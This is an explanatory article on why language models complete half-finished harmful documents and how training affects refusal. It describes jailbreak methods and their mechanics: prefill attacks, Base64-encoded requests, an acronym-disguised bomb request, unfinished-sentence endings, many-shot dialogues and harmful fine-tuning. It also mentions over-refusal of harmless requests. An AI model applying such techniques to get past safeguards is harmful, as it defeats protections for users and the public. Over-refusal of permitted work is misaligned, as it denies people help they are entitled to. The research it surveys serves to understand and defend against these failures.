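# Why AI models complete half-finished harmful documents, and how they can be trained to refuse

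## How language models continue text and learn to refuse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing text. Their developers also train them to refuse requests when the answer could do harm. A model that refuses a harmful request stated plainly sometimes complies when the same request arrives as a half-finished document, such as a list with empty items, a form, unfinished computer code, or an answer that someone has begun. Researchers have proposed several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

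A harmless case shows the pull towards completion. Suppose a user pastes this table into a chat, with no instruction at all:

| Step | Ingredient | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 g flour | Sift into a bowl |
| 2 | 500 ml milk | Whisk in slowly |
| 3 | | |

A language model would likely reply with a third row, probably about eggs. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In that collection, two complete table rows and a number 3 are nearly always followed by the rest of the third row. The first two rows also narrow down its contents to an ingredient with an amount, then a short instruction. Text rarely stops at that point to discuss whether the table should be completed.

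In symbols, the model gives every possible next token a probability

P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where x is the user's message and y_1 … y_(t−1) are the tokens of the answer so far. Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the answer and repeats the step. The formula makes no distinction between tokens that the model produced and tokens that came from somewhere else.

That last property makes it possible to use a prefill, a piece of text that someone places at the start of the model's own answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that if another party fixes the first k tokens, the model never draws those tokens. The first token it draws is y_(k+1), conditional on the request and the k fixed tokens. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model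 opens its answer to a certain harmful request with a refusal 98 times in 100. The other two times it opens by complying, then turns back to a refusal one time in ten. Without a prefill, it complies in 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of its answers. If someone supplies the compliant opening, every answer starts that way and the model complies in 90% of them, although its parameters are unchanged. Much of the dispute is about how often real models turn back, which is an empirical question.

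### Where the unfinished part sits

The recipe table above is in the user's message, so the model writes its reply from the first token and can write anything, including a refusal. The table still has some influence on the reply. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, notes that a prompt's formatting may carry over into the reply.

A prefill puts the table, or its first two rows, into the model's own answer, so the point where a refusal would normally begin has already passed. Prefills have ordinary uses too. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended an opening brace to make the model skip its preamble and output JSON, a structured data format. For long role-plays, it recommended a character's name in brackets to keep the model in character. Its worked example asks for a favourite colour and supplies the answer up to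 "it would be green because", so the model continues by justifying a choice that was made for it. Developers also used prefills to resume interrupted answers and, as Anthropic acknowledges, to avoid needless refusals.

Access to prefilling varies by model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* that it was available for DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, but for no OpenAI model after GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's newer models no longer support it, while Huawei Cloud still documented it in August 2026 for tasks such as completing code and drafting email replies. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and control how it generates text, so they can prefill its responses without anyone's permission.

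Gaps can also occur in two other places. In constrained decoding, software can impose a format on the model's output by blocking every token that would break it. A masked diffusion language model, which fills masked positions over several steps and in any order, can receive text with gaps between fixed words.

### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining alone does not specifically teach a model to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies. For harmful requests, the good reply is a refusal. Training raises the probability of each token in the example reply, given the tokens before it. This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but on a much smaller, carefully chosen dataset.

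Preference training comes next. Each request has two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For a harmful request, the refusal is marked as better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards or penalizes them.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how AI-related text in training data affects behaviour, follows the openly documented procedure behind the open model Olmo 3. It reports using 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mix, contributes 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Most of the rest teaches chat, mathematics, code and how to follow instructions precisely, including instructions about format.

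Most of the drop in unsafe answers seems to come from training on example answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Olmo 3 after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, which fell to 3.0% after training on example answers. The rate rose again after preference training, and was 3.9% for the finished chat version. On a second test set, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. The stages use different data as well as different methods, so preference training itself may not have caused the rise.

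*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, reports that the tuning that lowers attack success also increases over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the reward they used for GPT-5 as a product, r = h · s, where h scores the helpfulness of an answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A harmful answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, and a refusal that offers a useful alternative gets more. They also report that OpenAI's o3, which was trained with the older refusal approach, answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics and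 then refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. It had learned to react to the apparent intent of the request more than to the content of the answer.

### Counting failures

Most of the evidence in this field comes as an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which the output counts as harmful under a stated threshold. Human readers can decide what counts, but large studies mostly leave the decision to a judge model, a second model that scores the output of the first. Suppose a judge gives scores between 0 and 1 to three answers for each of five requests:

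| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The rate for the same fifteen answers depends on the threshold and the number of attempts counted. With one attempt per request and a threshold of 0.8, only request A counts, so the rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds request B and raises the rate to 40%. If a request counts when any of its three attempts succeeds, the rate is 40% at a threshold of 0.8 and 80% at 0.5.

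Published studies differ in their thresholds, judging rules and the number of attempts they allow. Struppek and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, require two judge models to agree, and allow five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, uses a threshold of 0.5. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), which generates attacks automatically, also reports the average over all thresholds, so its results don't rely on a single cutoff.

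The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. At 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes 98%. They also took 160 requests that an earlier study had put to the older model Llama 2 7B Chat once each, with a success rate of 31%. When they asked each one fifty times with highly random sampling and no attack, the rate was 83%, though their judge was not identical to the earlier one. A fair test of an attack therefore needs a control with the same number of tries. Struppek and colleagues used 115 plain queries per request as a control and got a harmful answer from DeepSeek-R1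 on 83% of requests. With every prefill available, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the recent models they compared, so prefilling adds something, but for DeepSeek-R1 it adds much less than a single-query baseline would suggest.

Judges also make mistakes, and these do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail on exactly half of all requests, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the errors fall differently, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The measuring method can shift results just as much: when Li and colleagues scored one fixed prefill on Gemini 2.0 Flash, matching against a list of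 strings gave 66% and a judge model 49%. On Gemini 2.0 Pro the order was reversed, 29% against 37%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 outputs on a five-level scale, with partial compliance and everything above it counting as harmful. Measured against these labels, the judge models did only slightly better than chance on average. This understates their general accuracy, because the sample contained only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged and left out the plain refusals that judges rarely get wrong. Still, accuracy varied with the attack and with the model under test. Models complete half-finished artifacts with rows, fields and fragments of code, whereas judges more often score prose, so there is good reason to check the judges' scores by hand.

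### The origin of the dispute

The argument over causes goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who asked why safety training fails and proposed two answers.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. In their main example, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking opening and then answer a harmful request. The model writes the opening because training penalizes it for refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining makes a refusal unlikely after that opening, so the model goes on to comply with the harmful request. Unlike in a true prefill, the model writes the opening itself.

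To test this, they replaced the opening with "Hello!", which doesn't commit the model to answering. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests with the original opening, 6% with the greeting and 3% with no attack. This fits the hypothesis, but the numbers are small, at about seven requests against two. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, refused every request with either opening. A companion test gave a clearer contrast. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when rules forbade the usual phrases of a refusal, and to none when those rules were reversed.

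The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it hasn't been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 3%. On this account, greater scale may open new gaps by giving models abilities that their safety training doesn't cover.

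The authors labelled all these answers by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear cases, and did not grade their quality. Their most quoted figure is that 100% of requests broke both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with a request counted as broken if any of 28 attacks succeeded. They had no access to the models' internals or training data, and they call their evidence for the two causes indirect. The models are long obsolete, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the scheme to test combined attacks. It describes the competing objectives as helpfulness and safety alone, leaving out text prediction, the objective most directly relevant to whether a model fills in an empty row in a table.

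Half-finished artifacts fit either cause. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization, yet a JSON object that the model has opened is also a commitment to go on, much like the cheerful opening. Three views have grown out of this ambiguity:

- On the coherence view, models tend to finish a structure that someone has begun, and refuse only when they reach a natural break.
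- On the first-words view, safety training mainly changes the opening tokens of an answer, so refusal fails once these are past.
- On the recognition view, models do not detect harm in formats that their safety training did not cover.

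## The view that models finish what is begun before they refuse

The coherence view is based on the fact that in ordinary writing, people hardly ever stop in the middle of a sentence to say they won't finish it. Someone who objects to a subject either doesn't start the sentence or finishes it and objects in the next one. A model that learned to predict text from such writing will give a refusal very little probability in mid-sentence and much more after a full stop. A refusal is similarly unlikely partway through a larger structure, such as the recipe table.

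Wei and colleagues had already used this argument to explain why a cheerful opening leads to compliance. On the coherence view, safety training can still make a model refuse at natural breaks, where text can plausibly change direction. A model could therefore detect harm but keep writing until the next break.

An example with invented probabilities shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model in the middle of a harmful answer has a 0.1% chance of turning to a refusal at each token within a sentence, and a 50% chance when the sentence ends. It gets through a 30-token sentence without refusing about 97% of the time (0.999^30), and then refuses half the time when the sentence ends. In a longer answer, the number of sentence breaks matters far more than the number of tokens. If the answer is 120 tokens split into four sentences, the model has to pass three full stops to reach the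 end of the fourth, which it does about 11% of the time (0.999^120 × 0.5^3). If the same 120 tokens form one run-on sentence, it reaches the end about 89% of the time.

How often a model completes a half-finished artifact depends heavily on what counts as a break. With a form of ten fields, each twelve tokens long, the model fills in the whole form about 0.2% of the time if the end of every field works like a full stop, but 89% of the time if only the end of the form does. Nearly all the evidence for the coherence view concerns sentences, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate for forms, tables and code.

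### Inside one jailbreak

The most detailed evidence comes from a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, began to explain how to make a bomb and then refused. Instead of writing the word "bomb", the user gave a nonsense phrase whose initials spell it, and asked the model to join the letters and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence that named some ingredients, and then declined to go into detail.

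The researchers worked with features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognizable concept, such as bombs or the start of a sentence. They built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features and drew graphs of how these raised or lowered the probability of each output token. The graphs only suggest what the original model does, so the researchers strengthened or suppressed features in the original and observed the output. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

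When the user asked the question plainly, features for "bomb" and the word "make" together activated features for making a bomb. Those features then activated features for harmful requests, which raised the probability of "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals.

In the disguised version, the chain did not start. Separate groups of features each handled one of the initials and raised the probability of part of the word, but the model had no representation of the whole word. It even misspelled the word about 10% of the time. The model therefore had not recognized anything to refuse at the point where a refusal would normally begin.

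The model also didn't refuse immediately after writing the word. Two features possibly linked to harmful requests were active by then, but only at about 30% and 10% of their levels on the plain question. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. To test this, they artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word. At ten times the strength it later reached on its own, the feature could produce an immediate refusal. More general bomb features never made refusal the most likely outcome at any strength they tried, and raised its probability to 6% at most.

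So far this is a failure of recognition, which the coherence view does little to explain. That view becomes relevant once the model restates the task in its own words. After the phrase "To make a bomb," the features for making a bomb were at roughly 80% of their level on the plain question, yet the model had only about a 5% chance of refusing at that point. After the next word, "mix", it named a specific chemical 56% of the time. In about 30% of completions it wrote something vague instead and added a clause saying it would not give instructions. Once it had named the chemical, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the sentence or clause ended.

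These figures complicate the view that a model can hardly ever refuse mid-sentence. The chance of refusing rose to nearly a third at a point where a relative clause could easily turn the sentence into a refusal, and fell again once the sentence had to continue with a list. The chance seems to depend on whether a refusal can follow grammatically, which is most obviously possible after a full stop but is also possible within a sentence.

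At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with "new sentence" features to raise the probability of "However". The researchers tested this link by switching off the "new sentence" features. When they held attention (the mechanism that carries information between tokens) fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly with "I". When they let attention change too, the model kept complying. The "new sentence" features therefore help cause the refusal, but largely through attention, which the graphs do not explain.

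A simpler test needed no access to the model's internals. If the model can refuse only by starting a new sentence, then an answer without sentence breaks should delay the refusal. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. In the exchange they print, the model continues to the end without refusing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the conclusion more strongly. It says that some features "pressure" the model to finish a sentence even after it has detected that it should refuse, and that the model managed to refuse only once the sentence was complete. That is true of the traced answer, but the 30% of completions that began refusing after "mix" did so before the sentence was complete. Refusal also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Replacing one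 word of the nonsense phrase with another that had the same initial made a refusal likely after "To make a bomb,", compared with 5% for the original prompt. The case establishes that grammar can delay a refusal in a model that has recognized the harm, but not how often this happens.

### When the answer opens with a refusal

If models tend to finish what they have begun, an opening refusal should also commit them to refusing. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found an example while looking for a baseline for the bomb study. They asked the same model how to *detect* a bomb, a harmless question. When "bomb" was spelled normally, the model gave sensible safety advice. When the word was spelled out letter by letter, the model refused to give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which they had not asked for.

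According to the graph, the word "creating" came from both the concept of a bomb and features for a refusal already under way, which had to be completed with something objectionable. Interventions supported this. When Chen and Lindsey suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with bomb detection, the actual subject of the question. When they suppressed the bomb features instead, the model still refused, but declined to identify or detect particular people. They conclude that "grammatical coherence cuts both ways", meaning that it can lead a model to complete a refusal as well as a harmful answer.

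The researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting, and they could not determine why the model began to refuse. The first-words view would also predict this behaviour, since on that view too the opening of an answer determines the rest.

### Nine unfinished endings

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, measured how common this pattern is with 210 harmful questions on subjects such as malware, fraud and physical harm. They asked each question in its complete form and in incomplete forms, which replaced the question mark with a comma and one of nine endings that call for a continuation. A harmless equivalent is "How can I keep bread fresh, for example," with nothing after it. They tested five chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and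 the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training.

Incomplete questions had a higher attack success rate in every model. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the measurement, and the appendix to the paper makes it possible to check several doubtful points:

| Measurement | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm score above 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| Score above 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
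| Score above 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| Score above 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one ending, main judge model | 32.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one ending, human judges | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no chat template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, no chat template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, with chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues counted any score above zero as a success, which is very lenient because the instructions to their judge model, Gemma 3 12B, describe scores up to 0.2 as "no harmful content". The headline rates therefore include answers that the judge rated harmless. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, however, the gap is still 8 percentage points, and the higher rate is nearly twice the complete rate, up from about one and a half times. Almost no answers in either condition score above 0.9, so the test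 provides little evidence about the most dangerous ones.

Using a single judge is also a minor problem. Human judges, a larger Llama model and OpenAI's moderation tool all rated fewer of the same outputs harmful than Gemma did, but they all found more harm after incomplete prompts. The moderation tool was the least sensitive, with 5.7% against 18.1%.

The chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, matters more. Without it, the model receives plain text and continues from the last word, with nothing to mark the unfinished sentence as the user's. Several of the sample outputs look like this. For example, Qwen3 32B followed a complete question with more sentences in the user's voice, including one about wanting to test the device in a back yard. The rate for complete questions in the judge comparison is also 32.9%, exactly the rate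 without a template, so the main results for Llama probably come from runs without one.

With the template in place, Llama's gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 1.5. On 210 questions, that is about three answers, which could easily be chance, but Kim and colleagues still count it as the same trend. Qwen3 4B's gap instead widens from 8 points to 23. Kim and colleagues don't explain this, although they remark elsewhere that the model tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing it outright. If the judge gives such answers a low score above zero, the lenient threshold would count them as successes, which might explain part of Qwen's high rates in both conditions.

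Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, isolated the effect of position more cleanly by putting the same half-finished sentence either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. The sentence promised help and broke off where the first instruction should come. Llama 2 7B Chat never complied when the sentence was in the user's message, but it complied with 16%, 26% and 58% of requests in three standard test sets when the sentence was in the answer. Qwen2.5 7B sometimes complied even when the words were in the user's message, but moving them to the answer raised its compliance rate by more than 30 percentage points on several sets.

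An unfinished sentence strongly affects the Llama models when they have to continue it as their own text, but has little or no effect when it is part of the user's message. This fits the coherence view, which concerns what a model does in the middle of its own sentence. It also limits what the view can explain, because a model is free to start a new sentence when someone pastes a half-finished table into a chat window. Qwen3's results suggest that unfinished text in the user's message does affect some models, but this evidence comes from one small model.

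### Which endings work, and where refusals fall

Of the nine endings, those that announce a method or open a numbered step produced the most harmful answers. A hypothetical ending and one that introduces a correction produced fewer than the complete question did. All nine leave the sentence equally unfinished, so incompleteness cannot be the only cause. Kim and colleagues suggest that an ending is dangerous when a refusal would read oddly after it. This fits the corrective ending well, since a word that signals a change of mind leads naturally into a refusal. It fits the hypothetical ending less obviously, and they suggest that the hypothetical framing makes the request seem more distant. They did not test either explanation.

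Results from two older OpenAI models only weakly support the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo had its highest average harm score after the ending that announces a method, as expected. GPT-4o had its lowest average score after the numbered step, even though that was one of the two most effective endings on the open-weight models. All these averages were below 0.1, which counts as harmless under the judge's instructions.

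Kim and colleagues measured refusal distance, the number of tokens a model writes before a refusal begins. Incomplete prompts increased it, and most refusals came after the end of a sentence. Grammar explains part of the second result, because a refusal is usually its own sentence and will nearly always follow another unless it opens the answer. The increase in distance is better evidence that models finish what is begun before they refuse, since we would not expect a model that could refuse at any point to do so later after an incomplete prompt.

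The distance increased further when the prompt also told the model not to end its sentence. This agrees with the punctuation test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the instruction also asked for as long a response as possible, which might delay a refusal by itself. Fine-tuning a model to refuse midway shortened the distance for some endings, but the effect did not carry over reliably to others.

### Neurons and attention heads

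If continuing and refusing compete, researchers should be able to find parts of the model that promote each one and shift the balance by adjusting them. Kim and colleagues tried this with individual neurons in Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. They looked for "termination neurons", whose activity correlates with full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and multiplied their activity by 0.25, 2 or 4 while the model wrote.

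Raising the value from 0.25 to 2 gave more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At 4, refusals became less common again and the models produced unrelated text. So a moderate push towards ending the sentence encouraged refusal, as the coherence view predicts, but the useful range was narrow.

They also looked for "continuation neurons", which were active when an instruction told the model to keep writing endlessly and inactive when an instruction told it to stop as soon as it detected a harmful request. Amplifying these neurons increased the share of harmful answers. However, only the second instruction mentions harm, so neurons that respond differently to the two may have as much to do with caution as with finishing sentences.

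In a further test on XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, reducing these neurons to a quarter of their normal activity made the models refuse more of the harmful requests, with little change on the harmless ones. Doubling or quadrupling their activity made the models answer more harmless requests and refuse fewer harmful ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a general suppression of refusal. If that is right, the neurons reduce refusals whether or not a sentence is unfinished, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the coherence view than the neurons' name implies.

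Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They identified the heads that contributed most to the difference between their two prompt positions and switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised attack success, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered it. They then multiplied the activity of a few of these heads by five in Llama 2 7B Chat. On one test set, amplifying a single continuation head raised the half-finished answer's success rate from 16% to 54%, and amplifying three raised it to 64%. Amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4%.

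Switching heads off had smaller effects. Removing three continuation heads lowered attack success from 16% to 11% on that set and from 58% to 44% on another, so most of the successful attacks still worked. Removing three safety heads raised the first figure from 16% to 34%, while removing three random heads barely changed it, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have produced the effect. The study did not test the heads on harmless text. It defines a continuation head by its effect on attack success, and a head that simply promotes compliance would meet the same definition. The name would be more convincing with evidence that these heads also help the model complete an ordinary recipe.

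They generated only 32 tokens of each answer and classified it by matching phrases. This is a particular weakness here because the coherence view predicts that refusals come late, so an answer that refused only at the end of a long first sentence could count as a success.

Sample answers from Llama 2 also count against this view. In two of them, the unmodified model breaks off the unfinished sentence and writes "I cannot fulfill your request", which is ungrammatical at that point. In a third, it completes the sentence in a way that condemns the request. When an answer was already under way, the model went on to produce harmful content in 16%, 26% and 58% of cases on the three sets. Safety training can therefore overcome whatever pressure there is to keep a sentence coherent, even in a model from 2023.

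### Filled rows as examples

A half-finished list influences a model through the items already present as well as through its missing ending. As in the recipe table, those items serve as examples to imitate. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns a task from its input while its parameters stay the same. If the first two items are harmful, they are evidence that the third should be harmful too.

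*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, with five dialogues, but it worked consistently with 256. GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of the period began to give undesirable answers on a test of personality traits after about 128 examples.

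The improvement followed a regular curve. If n is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response was

C · n^(−α) + K,

where C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how fast the model learns from further examples, and K is a floor. To see what this means, take invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and apply them to a single response. Its probability is e^(−4), or about 2%, after 4 examples, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

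Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised C but hardly changed α, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. In the invented case, doubling C means the model needs four times as many examples to reach any given probability, so the attack has to be longer but can still reach the same probability.

Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, so the attack probably exploits ordinary in-context learning, which developers want to keep. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the curve on Llama 3.1 8B. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success still rises with the number of harmful examples in recent models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

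Most half-finished lists have only a few filled items. More recent work suggests that a few can matter, although on the 2024 results they would hardly do so. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) asked four open-weight models 1,404 harmful questions, using prompts that mixed harmful and harmless examples in varying proportions. With just four examples in the prompt, the share of harmful ones made a statistically clear difference in three of the models. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, largely resisted even 128 examples.

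Harmless examples did not work as well as harmful ones at getting models to comply with harmful requests, so models learn more from the examples than that "the assistant complies". Adding harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a harmful request, and had no clear effect on Olmo 3.1 32B. In a mixture of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, Gemma complied 35 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. If the same holds for a partly completed table, the row just above the gap would have the most influence.

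*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses the same sensitivity for defence. In the models it tested, each harmful example moved the internal state further from the region associated with refusal. Adding a single safe example at the end of the prompt substantially reduced attack success.

Some evidence suggests that imitation is not the whole explanation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and found that length mattered more than content. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers, one example repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless filler text worked at least as well as harmful examples. This seems to contradict Dai and Patel, who found that harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B safer.

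The long-prompt experiments, however, began with an instruction that assigned the model a malicious role, whereas Dai and Patel presented their examples as earlier turns of a normal conversation. Filler may weaken the effect of safety training when something else in the prompt already encourages harm. A form or table of ordinary size is far too short to weaken it in this way, so imitation of its rows remains the more likely influence.

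Dai and Patel also tested whether models can copy the form of example answers without copying their compliance. They began every example answer with the same neutral label, and Llama 3.1 8B copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals. When the examples began with a cheerful offer of help instead, Llama copied the offer in about half of its refusals, while Gemma did so in 0.1%. In its simple form, the coherence view assumes that a refusal has to interrupt the structure the model is completing. Llama's behaviour suggests that a model can also refuse within that structure, for instance by writing the refusal in the empty cell of a table.

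## The view that refusal depends on the first words of the answer

Supporters of the first-words view think the unfinished structure matters less. They argue that a half-finished document can elicit harmful text because it takes the model past the first few tokens of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect. After those tokens, they argue, the model writes much as it would have before safety training, and it matters little whether the text is a table, code or an ordinary paragraph.

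If this view is right, a model should usually refuse a harmful version of the recipe table in a user's message but continue one in its own answer. It should also continue the table no more often than it continues two plain sentences of the same length. Deng and colleagues' test of position in Llama 2 fits the first prediction, but the second is harder to confirm.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known version of this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They called the problem shallow safety alignment and studied it in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, both now long out of date. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with a single phrase.

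They then tested how much such a phrase reduces harmful answers by itself. The pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively. When the researchers started each answer with a short refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Both models had already learned how a refusal continues during pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words likely.

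To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token. They took a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At each position k, both models received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and each gave a probability to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

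D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

Here π_aligned is the chat model, π_base is the pretrained model, and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The divergence is zero where the two models' predictions are identical.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the next token can only begin a refusal or continue the answer. At the first position, the pretrained model gives the refusal token a probability of 5% and the chat model gives it 98%, so the divergence is about 2.84 (using natural logarithms). Further into the harmful answer, the probabilities are 1% and 2%, and the divergence is about 0.004. Safety training has doubled the chance of a refusal there, but the chat model still continues the answer 98% of the time.

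The real models followed this pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. As expected, prefilling made harmful answers more likely. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave a harmful answer without a prefill, but the attack success rate was 42.1% when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase came from the first five prefilled tokens, as the view predicts. The rate of harmful answers then levelled off well short of 100%, which suggests that some of the model's caution did not depend on the first words of the answer. It is hard to judge how much, because even the pretrained model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the instructions when nothing was prefilled.

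An experiment by Qi and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the opening tokens matter. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples undid its safety training within a few steps and changed the first few tokens of its answers most. After the full fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the test instructions. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the rate was only 4.6%. For Gemma, the penalty reduced the rate from 81.6% to 1.9%. These results are for requests with no prefill.

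### Why training might stop at the opening

Part of the explanation is in the training data. People who write example refusals hardly ever begin with half of a harmful answer and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The probability of a harmful answer h is

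P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) · P(h_2 … h_n | x, h_1).

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to 0 while the second is 1, the model never gives the harmful answer on its own but always completes it once someone supplies the first token.

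Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training on an example refusal raises the probability p of each of its tokens by pushing up the token's score with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word 97%, because the refusal has become predictable, the push is 0.03. They prove that when a pretrained model can already predict the rest of a refusal with near certainty, training barely changes its predictions at the later positions.

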